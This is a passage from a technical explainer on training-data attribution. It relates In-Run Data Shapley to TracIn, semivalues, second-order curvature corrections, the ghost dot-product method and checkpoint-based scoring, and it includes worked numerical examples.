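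Wang and colleagues divide the update for a subset by the size of the full batch. They mention this convention only in a footnote, as a way to keep the formulas clean, but it affects the game. If the update averaged over the subset instead, the value of example 1 alone would be $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, the value of example 2 alone would be 0.8, and the value of the pair would still be 0.6. Example 1 would then add 0.4 if it joined first and subtract 0.2 if it joined second, so its Shapley value would be 0.1. Example 2's would be 0.5, and neither value would be a simple dot product.

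The formula therefore depends on the fixed divisor as well as on the Taylor approximation. The fixed divisor makes sense for dividing up the step the run actually took, since each example's gradient enters that step with weight $\eta_t / b$. Averaging over the subset is closer to training with a smaller batch.

Wang and colleagues write that their first-order score is equivalent to "TracIN-Ideal". Garima and colleagues use that name for the exact change in test loss, so the first-order score instead matches plain TracIn, the sum of gradient dot products. TracIn and TracIN-Ideal can differ widely, as they did for the identical examples $a$ and $b$ from the one-parameter model.

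When each batch contains one example, TracInIdeal matches exact, rather than first-order, In-Run Data Shapley. A game with one player has only one ordering, so the player's Shapley value is the full payoff, which here is the exact loss reduction at that step.

| | One example per step | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss reduction | TracInIdeal equals In-Run Data Shapley | Only In-Run Data Shapley has a definition |
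| First-order estimate | TracIn equals first-order In-Run Shapley | TracIn equals first-order In-Run Shapley |

Garima and colleagues left the case in the top right cell open. In-Run Data Shapley handles it by dividing the exact loss change from a batch among the batch's examples.

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treated a single gradient step as a marginal contribution a year before TracIn. It includes a less compute-intensive method called Gradient Shapley. For each of many random orders of the training examples, the method trains a new model in one pass, one example at a time, and credits each example with the change in performance at its own step. It then averages each example's credits over all the orders.

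If the performance measure is the loss on one test example, the credits from a single order are exactly the TracInIdeal scores for that run. In the one-parameter model, $a$ gets 0.375 when it comes first and 0.094 when it comes second. The average is 0.234, which is also its retraining-based Shapley value. Gradient Shapley averages over orders, so it describes the learning algorithm, whereas TracInIdeal keeps the one order that the run used. Gradient Shapley also used larger learning rates than ordinary training, to get the best model from a single pass, and the first-order approximation is less accurate at those rates. In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, it gave results similar to their main sampling method and better than leave-one-out.

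### Every semivalue gives the same score

The Shapley value is a semivalue, one of a family of rules that average marginal contributions but weight them differently. Dubey, Neyman and Weber described the whole family in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979). They wanted to measure a player's prospects in a given role, which does not require the shares to add up to the total.

Each semivalue corresponds to a probability distribution over numbers $t$ between 0 and 1. To compute the value of player $z$, draw $t$ from the distribution and let every other player join independently with probability $t$. Then record how much the payoff changes when $z$ joins them, and average over many draws. Four well-known rules differ only in the choice of $t$:

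- The Shapley value draws $t$ uniformly, which makes every group size equally likely.
- The Banzhaf value sets $t = \frac12$, which makes every subset equally likely.
- Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a beta distribution, whose two parameters shift the weight towards small or large groups.
- Leave-one-out sets $t = 1$, so that everyone else is always present.

Dubey and colleagues proved that the uniform distribution is the only one that satisfies the efficiency axiom.

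Machine learning researchers have argued for some of the alternatives. *Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that efficiency is not essential in machine learning and that giving small groups more weight better captures the effect of a single example. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which shares two authors with the In-Run paper, notes that tasks such as finding bad data use only the ranking of the scores. According to Wang and colleagues, the Banzhaf value is also more stable when training is random.

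These choices matter in retraining-based valuation. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) scored training examples once with accuracy as the payoff and once with the F1-score, another common measure of classifier quality. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94 for the Banzhaf value and −0.19 for the Shapley value. Because these correlations differ, the two rules must have ranked the examples differently under at least one of the payoffs.

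The differences disappear when the utility is additive. The table shows four semivalues for the two hospitals from the first section, which earn 6 and 4 points alone but 8 together, and for the two regression examples. With two players, the weights on joining first and joining second completely determine a semivalue. Beta Shapley has parameters 4 and 1 here, which Tamine and colleagues also use.

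| Rule | Weight on joining first | Weight on joining second | Hospitals $a$ and $b$ | Regression examples 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 and 3 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 and 3 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.6 and 3.6 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values always agree for two players. With three, the Shapley value gives each possible group size (0, 1 or 2) a weight of one third, while the Banzhaf value gives them weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter.

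The agreement in the last column holds for every additive utility and any number of players. If $z$ adds the same amount $c$ no matter who has already joined, its average marginal contribution is $c$ for every distribution of $t$. Dubey and colleagues made this part of the definition of a semivalue, with an axiom requiring that each player in an additive game receive the fixed amount it adds.

For the first-order payoff, the Banzhaf value, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out satisfy the same four axioms as the Shapley value and give the same scores. Efficiency normally separates the Shapley value from the other semivalues, but here every semivalue satisfies it. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, and that this settles which attribution framework to use.

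For an additive utility, the null player, symmetry and linearity axioms determine each example's value up to a common constant factor, even without efficiency. In the game whose utility is 1 when example $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, every other player is null and gets 0, and $i$ gets some number $k$. This $k$ is the same for all examples because $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable in the sum of their two games, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Any additive utility is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity each example gets $k$ times its weight. Efficiency then only sets $k = 1$, which doesn't change the ranking. Ghorbani and Zou claim that the three axioms fix the formula up to a constant factor for every utility, which is false.

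Additivity also removes the main practical reason to prefer the Shapley value to simpler scores. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that one of its major advantages is that it accounts for how examples interact in every subset. For instance, two examples that teach the same thing should be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. The first-order payoff contains no such interactions, so each example would get the same score at a step if it were alone in the batch and $\eta_t$ were unchanged.

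A compensating benefit of the first-order approximation is that its Shapley values preserve the payoff of every subset. In general, the Shapley value compresses the payoffs of all subsets into one number per player, so very different games can produce the same scores. Tian and colleagues point out that an additive utility is an extreme case in which nothing is lost, because the payoff of any subset equals the sum of its members' scores. For a batch of 16, 16 scores are enough to recover all 65,536 first-order payoffs.

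### TracIn as an approximation to a Shapley value

Wang and colleagues say their result gives "a new understanding" of TracIn, as an approximation to In-Run Data Shapley. This holds even though averaging over subsets changes nothing in the first-order game, because it does change the values in the exact game that the first-order game approximates.

The terms in TracIn's batch formula add up to an estimate of the batch's total loss reduction, but there was no exact share for each term to estimate until exact In-Run Data Shapley defined one. The Shapley axioms also give a reason for dividing the first-order total term by term, where Garima and colleagues had relied on the form of the sum. An equal split, for example, would violate the null player axiom, because it would give a share to an example whose gradient has a dot product of zero with the test gradient.

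The gradient dot product is also the first-order approximation of the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score in the exact one-step game, so TracIn approximates all three equally well to first order. They differ only in terms of order $\eta_t^2$ and higher. The best reason to single out the Shapley value is that its scores add up exactly to the loss reduction. Garima and colleagues built TracInIdeal to have this property, and among the semivalues only the Shapley value has it for every exact one-step game. Someone who cares only about rankings has less reason to prefer the Shapley value.

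Wang and colleagues also see an advantage in the first-order scores being exact Shapley values of an approximate payoff. Estimates from randomly sampled orders are noisy and can give two identical examples in the same batch different scores, which violates symmetry. The dot product always gives them the same score, but so does any deterministic formula that depends only on an example's own gradient.

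A result in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) suggests that the link between Shapley values and gradient inner products extends beyond the one-step game. In that paper, the players are whole datasets, and the payoff depends on the average of the pooled data's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the data. As the number of datasets grows, the leading term of each dataset's exact Shapley value is determined by the inner product of the payoff's gradient and a vector that measures how the dataset differs from the surrounding population.

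That game has no training steps, so it doesn't apply directly to TracIn. But its inner product comes from the exact Shapley value, without first replacing the payoff with a linear one. Averaging over group sizes also matters there, because adding a dataset to a small pool moves the average more than adding it to a large one.

Experiments have to show how well TracIn approximates the exact Shapley values of a real training step. Garima and colleagues checked only the batch totals, but Wang and colleagues tested how the total is divided among the examples, using GPT-2 at training step 3,500 with a batch of 16. They estimated the exact Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the batch and compared them with the first-order scores.

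At a learning rate of 0.0003, the typical error was about 0.0003. At twice that rate, the error was 0.0012, and the rank correlation between the dot products and the full Shapley values was 0.99. The rank correlation fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005, far higher than usual for training language models. These figures come from one point in the training of one small model, but they indicate that at ordinary learning rates the dot products rank the examples in a batch almost exactly as the full Shapley values do.

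## Interactions between examples in the same batch

The gradient dot product gives an example the same score at a step regardless of what else is in the batch. But the test loss is curved, so the benefit of one example's gradient depends on how far the other gradients in the batch move the parameters. The exact Shapley value of the one-step game accounts for this dependence. It also provides a rule for dividing a batch's true loss change among its examples, which Garima and colleagues lacked when they restricted TracInIdeal to one example per step.

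The small batch for which an equal split failed, with one correctly labeled and one mislabeled example, shows the rule at work. At the learning rate of 0.5, each of the two gradients moves the parameter by 0.25. The Shapley value requires the test loss after a step on every subset:

| Examples in the step | Parameter after the step | Test loss | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
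| Correct example only | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.219 |
| Mislabeled example only | −0.25 | 0.781 | −0.281 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

If the correctly labeled example joins first, it adds 0.219. If it joins second, it undoes the damage from the mislabeled one and adds 0.281. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and the mislabeled example gets −0.25. These two values sum to zero, which is the true change in the loss, whereas the leave-one-out values, 0.281 and −0.219, sum to about 0.06.

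In this batch the exact values equal the TracIn scores because the two gradients cancel. In most batches the two sets of scores differ, and the exact values take too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore keep one more term of the Taylor expansion, which captures how pairs of examples affect each other.

### The second-order formula

The first-order estimate treats the test loss as a straight line. The next term measures its curvature through the Hessian $H_t$, the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss at $w_t$. For two directions $u$ and $v$, the number $u^\top H_t v$ is the rate at which the slope of the loss along $u$ changes as the parameters move along $v$. With this term included, the payoff of a subset $S$ of the batch is

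$$U_t^{(2)}(S) = \sum_{z \in S} c_t(z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_t(z)\Big)^{\!\top} H_t \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_t(z)\Big)$$

where $c_t(z) = \eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot g_t(z)$ is the first-order score. If the loss curves upwards along the step, the slope flattens on the way down, and the step achieves less than the straight line predicts. This is why the new term has a minus sign.

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each example and one for each pair. Write $q(y, z) = \eta_t^2 \, g_t(y)^\top H_t \, g_t(z)$. Since the Hessian is symmetric, each pair appears twice, which cancels the factor of one half:

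$$U_t^{(2)}(S) = \sum_{z \in S} \Big[ c_t(z) - \tfrac12 q(z,z) \Big] - \sum_{\{y,z\} \subseteq S} q(y,z)$$

By linearity, we can find the Shapley values of the two sums separately. The first sum is additive, so each example keeps its own term. In the second sum, each pair is a tiny game that pays $-q(y,z)$ if both examples are present and nothing otherwise. In a random order, $y$ comes before $z$ half the time, and only then does the arrival of $z$ complete the pair. Each member therefore gets half of the pair's payoff:

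$$\phi_z = c_t(z) - \tfrac12 q(z,z) - \tfrac12 \sum_{y \in B_t,\, y \neq z} q(y,z) = c_t(z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, g_t(z)^\top H_t \sum_{y \in B_t} g_t(y)$$

This is Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues with the sign reversed. They prove it by summing directly over all subset sizes. The last step is simple because an example's own curvature term has a factor of one half from the Taylor expansion, and the pair terms get the same factor from the equal split.

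The equal split is a general property of the Shapley value. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves it for methods that explain a prediction by its input features, where two interacting features each get half of their interaction and three each get a third.

The formula looks unlike a gradient dot product, but it is very nearly one. The parameters move by $\Delta_t = -\eta_t \sum_{y \in B_t} g_t(y)$ at this step, so

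$$\phi_z = \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot \Big[ g_t(z') + \tfrac12 H_t \Delta_t \Big]$$

The bracket estimates the test gradient halfway between $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$. Second-order In-Run Shapley is thus TracIn with the test gradient taken at the middle of the step instead of the start. The bracket is the same for every example in the batch, which keeps the computation manageable. Wang and colleagues' implementation needs one additional backward pass per step, which roughly halves the training speed.

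### The regression example at second order

In the regression example from the previous section, the first-order scores were 0.2 and 0.4, and the true loss reduction was 0.555. The test input is (1, 0), so the test loss curves only along the first parameter, and its Hessian has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The two training gradients, (−1, 0) and (−2, −2), sum to (−3, −2).

Example 1 has $g^\top H_t \sum g = (-1)(-3) = 3$, so its correction is $\frac{0.1^2}{2} \times 3 = 0.015$. The correction for example 2 is twice as large. The second-order scores are 0.185 and 0.37, which sum to exactly 0.555, the actual decrease in test loss, because the loss is quadratic and its Taylor expansion ends at the second-order term. Using the test gradient at the midpoint of the step gives the same scores. The parameters there are (0.15, 0.1) and the test gradient is (−1.85, 0). Its dot products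 with the two training gradients are 1.85 and 3.7, and multiplying them by the learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.185 and 0.37.

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (TracIn) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 0.185 | 0.37 | 0.555 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.191 | 0.376 | 0.567 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.175 | 0.36 | 0.535 |

All four rules gave the same scores in the first-order game. The scores now differ because example 1 adds 0.195 if it joins first but 0.175 if it joins second, and the rules weight these cases differently.

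The correction lowered both Shapley scores by 7.5%, so the ranking could not change. This happens whenever a model has a single output that is linear in its parameters and there is only one test example. The test loss then curves only along the test gradient, so the correction multiplies every score in the batch by the same factor. The correction can reorder the examples only if the test loss curves in more than one direction, as it does for a large network or for a test set with several different examples.

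### Duplicates in one batch

Wang and colleagues illustrate the new term with copies of an example, which should share the credit for their combined effect. If the two identical examples $a$ and $b$ from the one-parameter model are in the same batch, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an update that sums the gradients, their first-order scores are 0.5 each, a total of 1. But the test loss starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero. The second-order scores are 0.25 each, and their sum matches the true reduction of 0.5.

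A third example, $c$, shows how the correction distinguishes copies from an example that contributes something new. The model has two parameters, which both start at 0. Examples $a$ and $b$ have the input (1, 0) and $c$ has the input (0, 1), all with target 1. The test set contains one example with each input, so the total test loss starts at 1. The step moves the parameters to (1, 0.5) and reduces the loss by 0.875.

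| Example | First-order | Second-order Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The dot product gives the three examples the same score, although the second copy of the (1, 0) example added much less than $c$ did. $c$ has the highest second-order score. Without its copy, $a$ would also have scored 0.375.

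Near-copies have a similar effect, and labels matter as well as inputs. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a closely related pair term for influence functions. They show that in a two-class classifier, similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels are worth more together than separately because the pair marks out the boundary between the classes. The same argument works for a single training step. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. This difference has opposite signs for the two classes, so changing the label of one example in a pair flips the sign of the pair term.

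*Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different group on choosing fine-tuning data, simplifies the pair term further by treating the test loss as equally curved in all directions. The term then depends only on the dot product of the two training gradients. Two examples whose gradients align equally well with the test gradient can be redundant or complementary, depending on how their gradients align with each other, but this doesn't affect their first-order scores.

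All this assumes that the loss curves upwards, but a neural network's test loss can also curve downwards along some directions, where the slope steepens as the parameters move. Two copies of an example whose gradient lies along such a direction would each score more in the same batch than either would alone. That is the correct division of the loss change for that step, though it conflicts with the idea that duplicates should share credit.

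The correction also counts only copies of an example in the same batch, because the sum in Theorem 4 runs over the batch. This is narrower than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that an example's contribution will fall if the training set contains many copies of it. One of their experiments ranked 320,000 training texts from a run with a batch size of 16. If the batches are random and a text has one copy, the chance that the two share a batch is about 1 in 21,000. Copies would have to make up several percent of the data before a typical copy shared a batch with another. Copies in different batches affect each other only through the order in which training reaches them.

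Unlike first-order scores, second-order scores don't always add up to the payoff of a subset. Each example's score includes half of its pair term with every other example in the batch, even those outside the subset. In the table above, $a$ and $c$ score a total of 0.625, but a step on those two examples alone would have reduced the loss by 0.75. Recovering the payoff of every subset of a batch of 16 takes 16 individual terms and 120 pair terms.

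Someone who wants to know the effect of a whole group should therefore keep the pair terms separate, as Heo and colleagues do. They estimated the effect of removing groups of training examples and checked the estimates by retraining. On six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, adding the pair term predicted the retraining results substantially better than summing individual influences. However, their groups act on the whole of training, where redundancy can build up far more than in a single small step.

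### Other rules that give the same correction

Rules other than the Shapley value still lead to this formula. For any semivalue, the share of a pair term that goes to $z$ is the probability that $y$ is already present when $z$ joins, which is the average of $t$ under that semivalue's distribution. This average is one half for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, so they agree at second order for every batch size. It is 1 for leave-one-out, which therefore assigns the whole pair term to each member of the pair, and 0.2 for Beta Shapley with parameters 4 and 1.

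Efficiency at second order requires only that the average of $t$ be one half. The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when three examples interact, because $z$ then completes the trio only if the other two are present. The probability of this is the average of $t^2$, which is a third for the Shapley value and a quarter for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value therefore leaves a quarter of the interaction unassigned. This gap is of order $\eta_t^3$, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on terms that neither of Wang and colleagues' formulas includes.

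One can also derive the correction without subsets. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a prediction by its input features, moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes it as a direct translation of the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for games with infinitely many, infinitely small players. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) defines a tiny player's value as what it adds to a perfectly representative sample containing a proportion $t$ of all the players, averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1.

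Applied to a training step, this means moving the parameters in a straight line from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, so that every example's gradient enters gradually and at the same pace. The training gradients stay fixed while the test gradient changes along the way:

$$\psi_z = \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla \ell(w_t + s \Delta_t, z') \, ds$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these scores sum to exactly $\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')$ for a batch of any size. To second order, the test gradient changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average is its value at the midpoint, $g_t(z') + \frac12 H_t \Delta_t$, which is the bracketed term in the second-order Shapley formula.

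The theorem that inspired TracInIdeal also gives a way to extend it to batches. Garima and colleagues mention in a footnote that training moves in discrete steps, whereas the theorem needs a continuous path. The straight line between consecutive parameter vectors supplies that path. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) later used this construction for a model's output instead of its loss. It integrates the test gradient along each update with the training gradients held fixed, and so writes the trained model exactly as a sum over training steps.

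The integral and the exact Shapley value differ from third order onwards. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compares the two on the function $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a third of the interaction $x_1 x_2^2$, because $x_1$ is one of its three factors. The Shapley value gives $x_1$ half, because it depends only on which variables are present. In a training step, the same difference arises for a third-order term in which one example's gradient appears once and another's appears twice.

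Both divisions sum to the true loss change, so neither is more correct. A few test gradients along the line closely approximate the integral for a batch of any size, while exact Shapley values require losses for many subsets. But Shapley values are easier to interpret, because they are defined by steps that leave out whole examples, whereas the integral uses steps in which every example is partly present.

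### How much the correction matters in practice

The dot product is proportional to the learning rate and the correction to its square. In the regression example the correction was 7.5% of each score, and with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 it would be 0.75%. If the gradients are averaged, the correction contains their mean instead of their sum, so its share of the score doesn't grow with batch size. That share depends on the learning rate and on how large and how well aligned the gradients in the batch are.

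When Wang and colleagues compared their scores with sampled Shapley values for a GPT-2 batch, the second-order correction made no visible difference. At the two higher learning rates, 0.0006 and 0.005, they reported the same error and rank correlation for the first- and second-order scores. If the pair terms missing from the first-order scores were the main source of error, the second-order scores should have been visibly more accurate, especially at the highest learning rate.

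The error also grows unevenly with the learning rate. Doubling the rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006 multiplied the error by four, as expected from a missing term proportional to the square of the learning rate. If that pattern held, raising the rate about eightfold to 0.005 should have increased the error to roughly 0.08, but it was only 0.0017. The batch or the test text may have differed between the tests, or the quadratic pattern may break down for such large steps. Three measurements on one small model are too few to show how the error grows.

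In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order Taylor estimate of GPT-2's one-step loss change was already accurate, and that adding the second-order term did not notably improve it.

These tests may understate the correction for real training steps. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but scored the examples as if each step were plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the gradient and typically moves the parameters much further at the same learning rate. Longer steps have larger curvature terms, so a plain step at a learning rate chosen for AdamW is an easy test of the first-order approximation.

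The second-order term looks better in a retrieval test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and patent filings. For each source, they took a random batch of validation texts and measured what share of the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts came from the same source. They divided that share by the source's share of the whole dataset, so a random ranking would score about 1. The table shows eight of the 16 sources and includes results for BM25, a keyword search based on word frequencies.

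| Source | First-order | Second-order | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 14.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | 10.4 | 16.6 | 28.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 8.7 | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 16.3 | 20.0 | 37.2 |
| FreeLaw | 14.6 | 16.9 | 72.6 |
| ArXiv | 48.4 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| GitHub | 30.5 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| PhilPapers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The second-order scores did better than the first-order scores on 14 of the 16 sources. If the two methods were equally good and the sources independent, second order would win on 14 or more about once in 500 times. The sources are not independent, since the scores presumably come from the same training run, and each source has only one batch of validation texts. Still, gains such as the one for Gutenberg books are too large to dismiss easily. Keyword search beat the second-order scores on 11 of the 16 sources, so the correction doesn't make gradient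 scores the best tool for this task.

These gains are hard to reconcile with how little the second-order term changed the accuracy of the scores at a single step. The explanation may be that the correction is largest for examples with large gradients, since an example's own curvature term grows with the square of its gradient's size, while the dot product grows only in proportion. Such examples tend to score highly for unrelated test texts, so a penalty that falls mainly on them could remove many irrelevant texts from the top 1,000 while hardly changing the other scores. Wang and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, the second-order term improves retrieval mostly by lowering the scores of outliers, and much less by detecting redundancy between examples.

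The first-order and second-order scores performed almost equally well in Wang and colleagues' other comparisons. For each of several training texts, they had GPT-4 write a new text on a similar topic, then checked where the original ranked among 320,000 training texts. The average rank was 146 with the first-order scores and 142 with the second-order ones. In a search for wrong labels among 1,000 images, the probability that a mislabeled image ranked as worse than a correctly labeled one was 0.678 for the first-order scores and 0.680 for the second-order ones, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. None of these experiments deliberately placed duplicates in the same batch, where the two scores should differ most clearly in theory.

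## Scoring at every step or only at saved checkpoints

Scoring a whole run requires a gradient dot product for every training example at every step that used it. Garima and colleagues did this on a small network but considered it impractical for long training runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces an algorithm, the ghost dot-product, that computes these dot products during ordinary training with little extra work. The paper's other contribution is to interpret the gradient dot product as a Shapley value. The algorithm can compute TracIn scores without this interpretation, which holds however the scores are computed.

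### Why per-step scores seemed impractical

Each term in the TracIn sum depends on the parameters from its own step, so scoring a finished run requires either replaying it or having saved the parameters at every step. The parameters of the smallest GPT-2 take up about half a gigabyte, so saving them at each of 500,000 steps, the maximum that Wang and colleagues set for their runs, would take about 250 terabytes. Scoring during training avoids this storage, but the test examples must be ready before training starts.

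Scoring during training also requires a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training processes the whole batch together, which is fast on a graphics processor but produces only the combined gradient. The simplest way to get separate gradients is to process the examples one at a time, which is at least 16 times slower for a batch of 16.

Wang and colleagues write that others had described per-step scoring as computationally infeasible and that their method "completely overcomes this problem". The method removes the need to compute each example's gradient separately, but the test examples must still be available before training starts.

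### The ghost dot-product

Much of a neural network consists of linear layers, which compute an output $s = Wa$ from an input vector $a$ and a weight matrix $W$. Training computes gradients in two passes. The forward pass runs from the first layer to the last and computes each layer's input and output, then the loss. The backward pass runs from the loss back to the first layer and computes the gradient $b$ of the loss with respect to each layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the layer's weights is the matrix $b a^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_i a_j$.

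If a training example has the vectors $a$ and $b$ at this layer and a test example has $a'$ and $b'$, the dot product of their weight gradients factors into two much smaller ones:

$$\sum_{i,j} (b_i a_j)(b'_i a'_j) = \Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i b'_i\Big) = (a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$$

Here is the calculation for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Input | Output gradient | Weight gradient (rows) |
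|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 6), (1, 2) |
| Test example | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1), (−2, −1) |

Multiplying the two weight gradients entry by entry gives $6 + 6 - 2 - 2 = 8$. The short route gives $a \cdot a' = 4$ and $b \cdot b' = 2$, whose product is also 8. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the long route takes a million multiplications and the short one about 2,000. The short route is called "ghost" because the weight gradients never have to exist in memory.

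A training step with scoring then works as follows:

1. Add the test example to the batch and run one forward pass.
2. Run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. Each example's output affects only its own loss, so the pass yields every example's own $b$.
3. For each training example, compute $(a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$ at every layer, add up the results and multiply by the learning rate. This is the example's first-order score at this step.
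4. Build the parameter update from the training examples' vectors only, so that the test example doesn't affect the model.

Nautiyal (2026) points out in *Traceprop* that the second step fails for networks with batch normalization, which rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch. Language models normally use layer normalization, which doesn't mix examples.

Text adds a complication, because a layer processes every token, and the weight gradient is a sum over tokens. For two texts of $T$ tokens each, the dot product becomes

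$$\sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_s \cdot a'_t)(b_s \cdot b'_t)$$

This requires two tables of $T \times T$ numbers. At 1,024 tokens, the maximum in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the tables hold about 2.1 million numbers. If a layer has fewer weights than that, forming its weight gradients takes less memory, and one backward pass is still enough.

Researchers in differential privacy, who need the length of each example's gradient, had already used the same factorization under the name "ghost clipping". Garima and colleagues had also published it in an appendix in 2020 as a way to speed up TracIn. Wang and colleagues added a way to run it during training, when the vectors are already in memory, and to get the parameter update from the same pass.

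### Speed, and the need for test data in advance

Wang and colleagues measured the speed of each method while training GPT-2 Small on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory:

| Method | Training texts per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
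| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order scoring slowed training by about 7.5%. Wang and colleagues describe the ghost methods as more than 30 times faster than the direct ones, but in their measurements the speedup was about 17 times for first-order scoring and 19 times for second-order scoring.

The 7.5% slowdown depends on the number of test texts. Adding one test text to a batch of 16 increases the work by about 6%, which would explain most of the slowdown if the speed test used that batch size. Each further test text adds about the same amount of work, so scoring every step against a large test set would be considerably slower.

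A more serious limitation of In-Run Data Shapley is that the test data must be chosen before training. Wang and colleagues note that this does no harm when the test data is a public benchmark or has been fixed by a competition or regulator. But they also recommend run-specific scores for explaining a deployed model's behaviour, and nobody can know before training which outputs will need explaining. For such cases they suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from those, as TracInCP does, though they say it is unclear which checkpoints to keep. TracInCP can score a new test example at any time, as long as the checkpoints and training data still exist.

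A compromise is to store compressed training gradients during training. Nautiyal did this while fine-tuning Pythia language models with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The logging, which included curvature statistics for rescaling the gradients, added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. One can then use the stored gradients to answer later queries without rerunning training.

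The gradients computed during training supply only half of each dot product in TracIn. The other half is the test example's gradient at the same parameters, and the next training step overwrites those parameters unless they were saved. If the test gradient comes from the finished model instead, the scores no longer approximate each example's share of the loss reduction.

### What a few checkpoints miss

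Checkpoint scores reflect what the model was still learning at that checkpoint. For instance, suppose a linear model has two parameters that start at 0 and uses the squared loss from the regression example. Training example 1 has the input (2, 0) and target 2, and example 2 has the input (0, 1) and target 1. The test set contains the same two examples. Training takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and each step sums the gradients of both examples.

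| Dot product times learning rate | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| After 5 steps | 0.0097 | 0.035 |
| After 10 steps | 0.00006 | 0.012 |
| Sum over all ten steps (TracIn) | 2.5 | 0.46 |

The model learns example 1 quickly, and that example accounts for most of the improvement. The test loss falls by 2.0 on the first input and by 0.44 on the second. But the score from the final checkpoint is about 200 times higher for example 2 than for example 1. Using the checkpoints after steps 5 and 10 doesn't correct the order, because the model has almost finished learning example 1 by step 5. Only a checkpoint from the first few steps would correct it.

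Something similar happens in real networks. On CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues compared the mislabeled images that ranked in the top 10% at each of three checkpoints. There were more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150, presumably because the network learned the classes at different times. They took this as a reason to use several checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues argue that checkpoint scores may deviate significantly from the per-step sum and depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. The example above supports this in principle, but they did not measure the deviation. The best direct evidence is still the 2020 MNIST experiment, which covered one small network and one task. In it, the per-step sum found wrong labels only slightly sooner than the checkpoint sum. If the aim is to divide up a run's loss reduction, the early steps matter a great deal, and checkpoint sums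 could be far less accurate.

### Last layers and the cancellation effect

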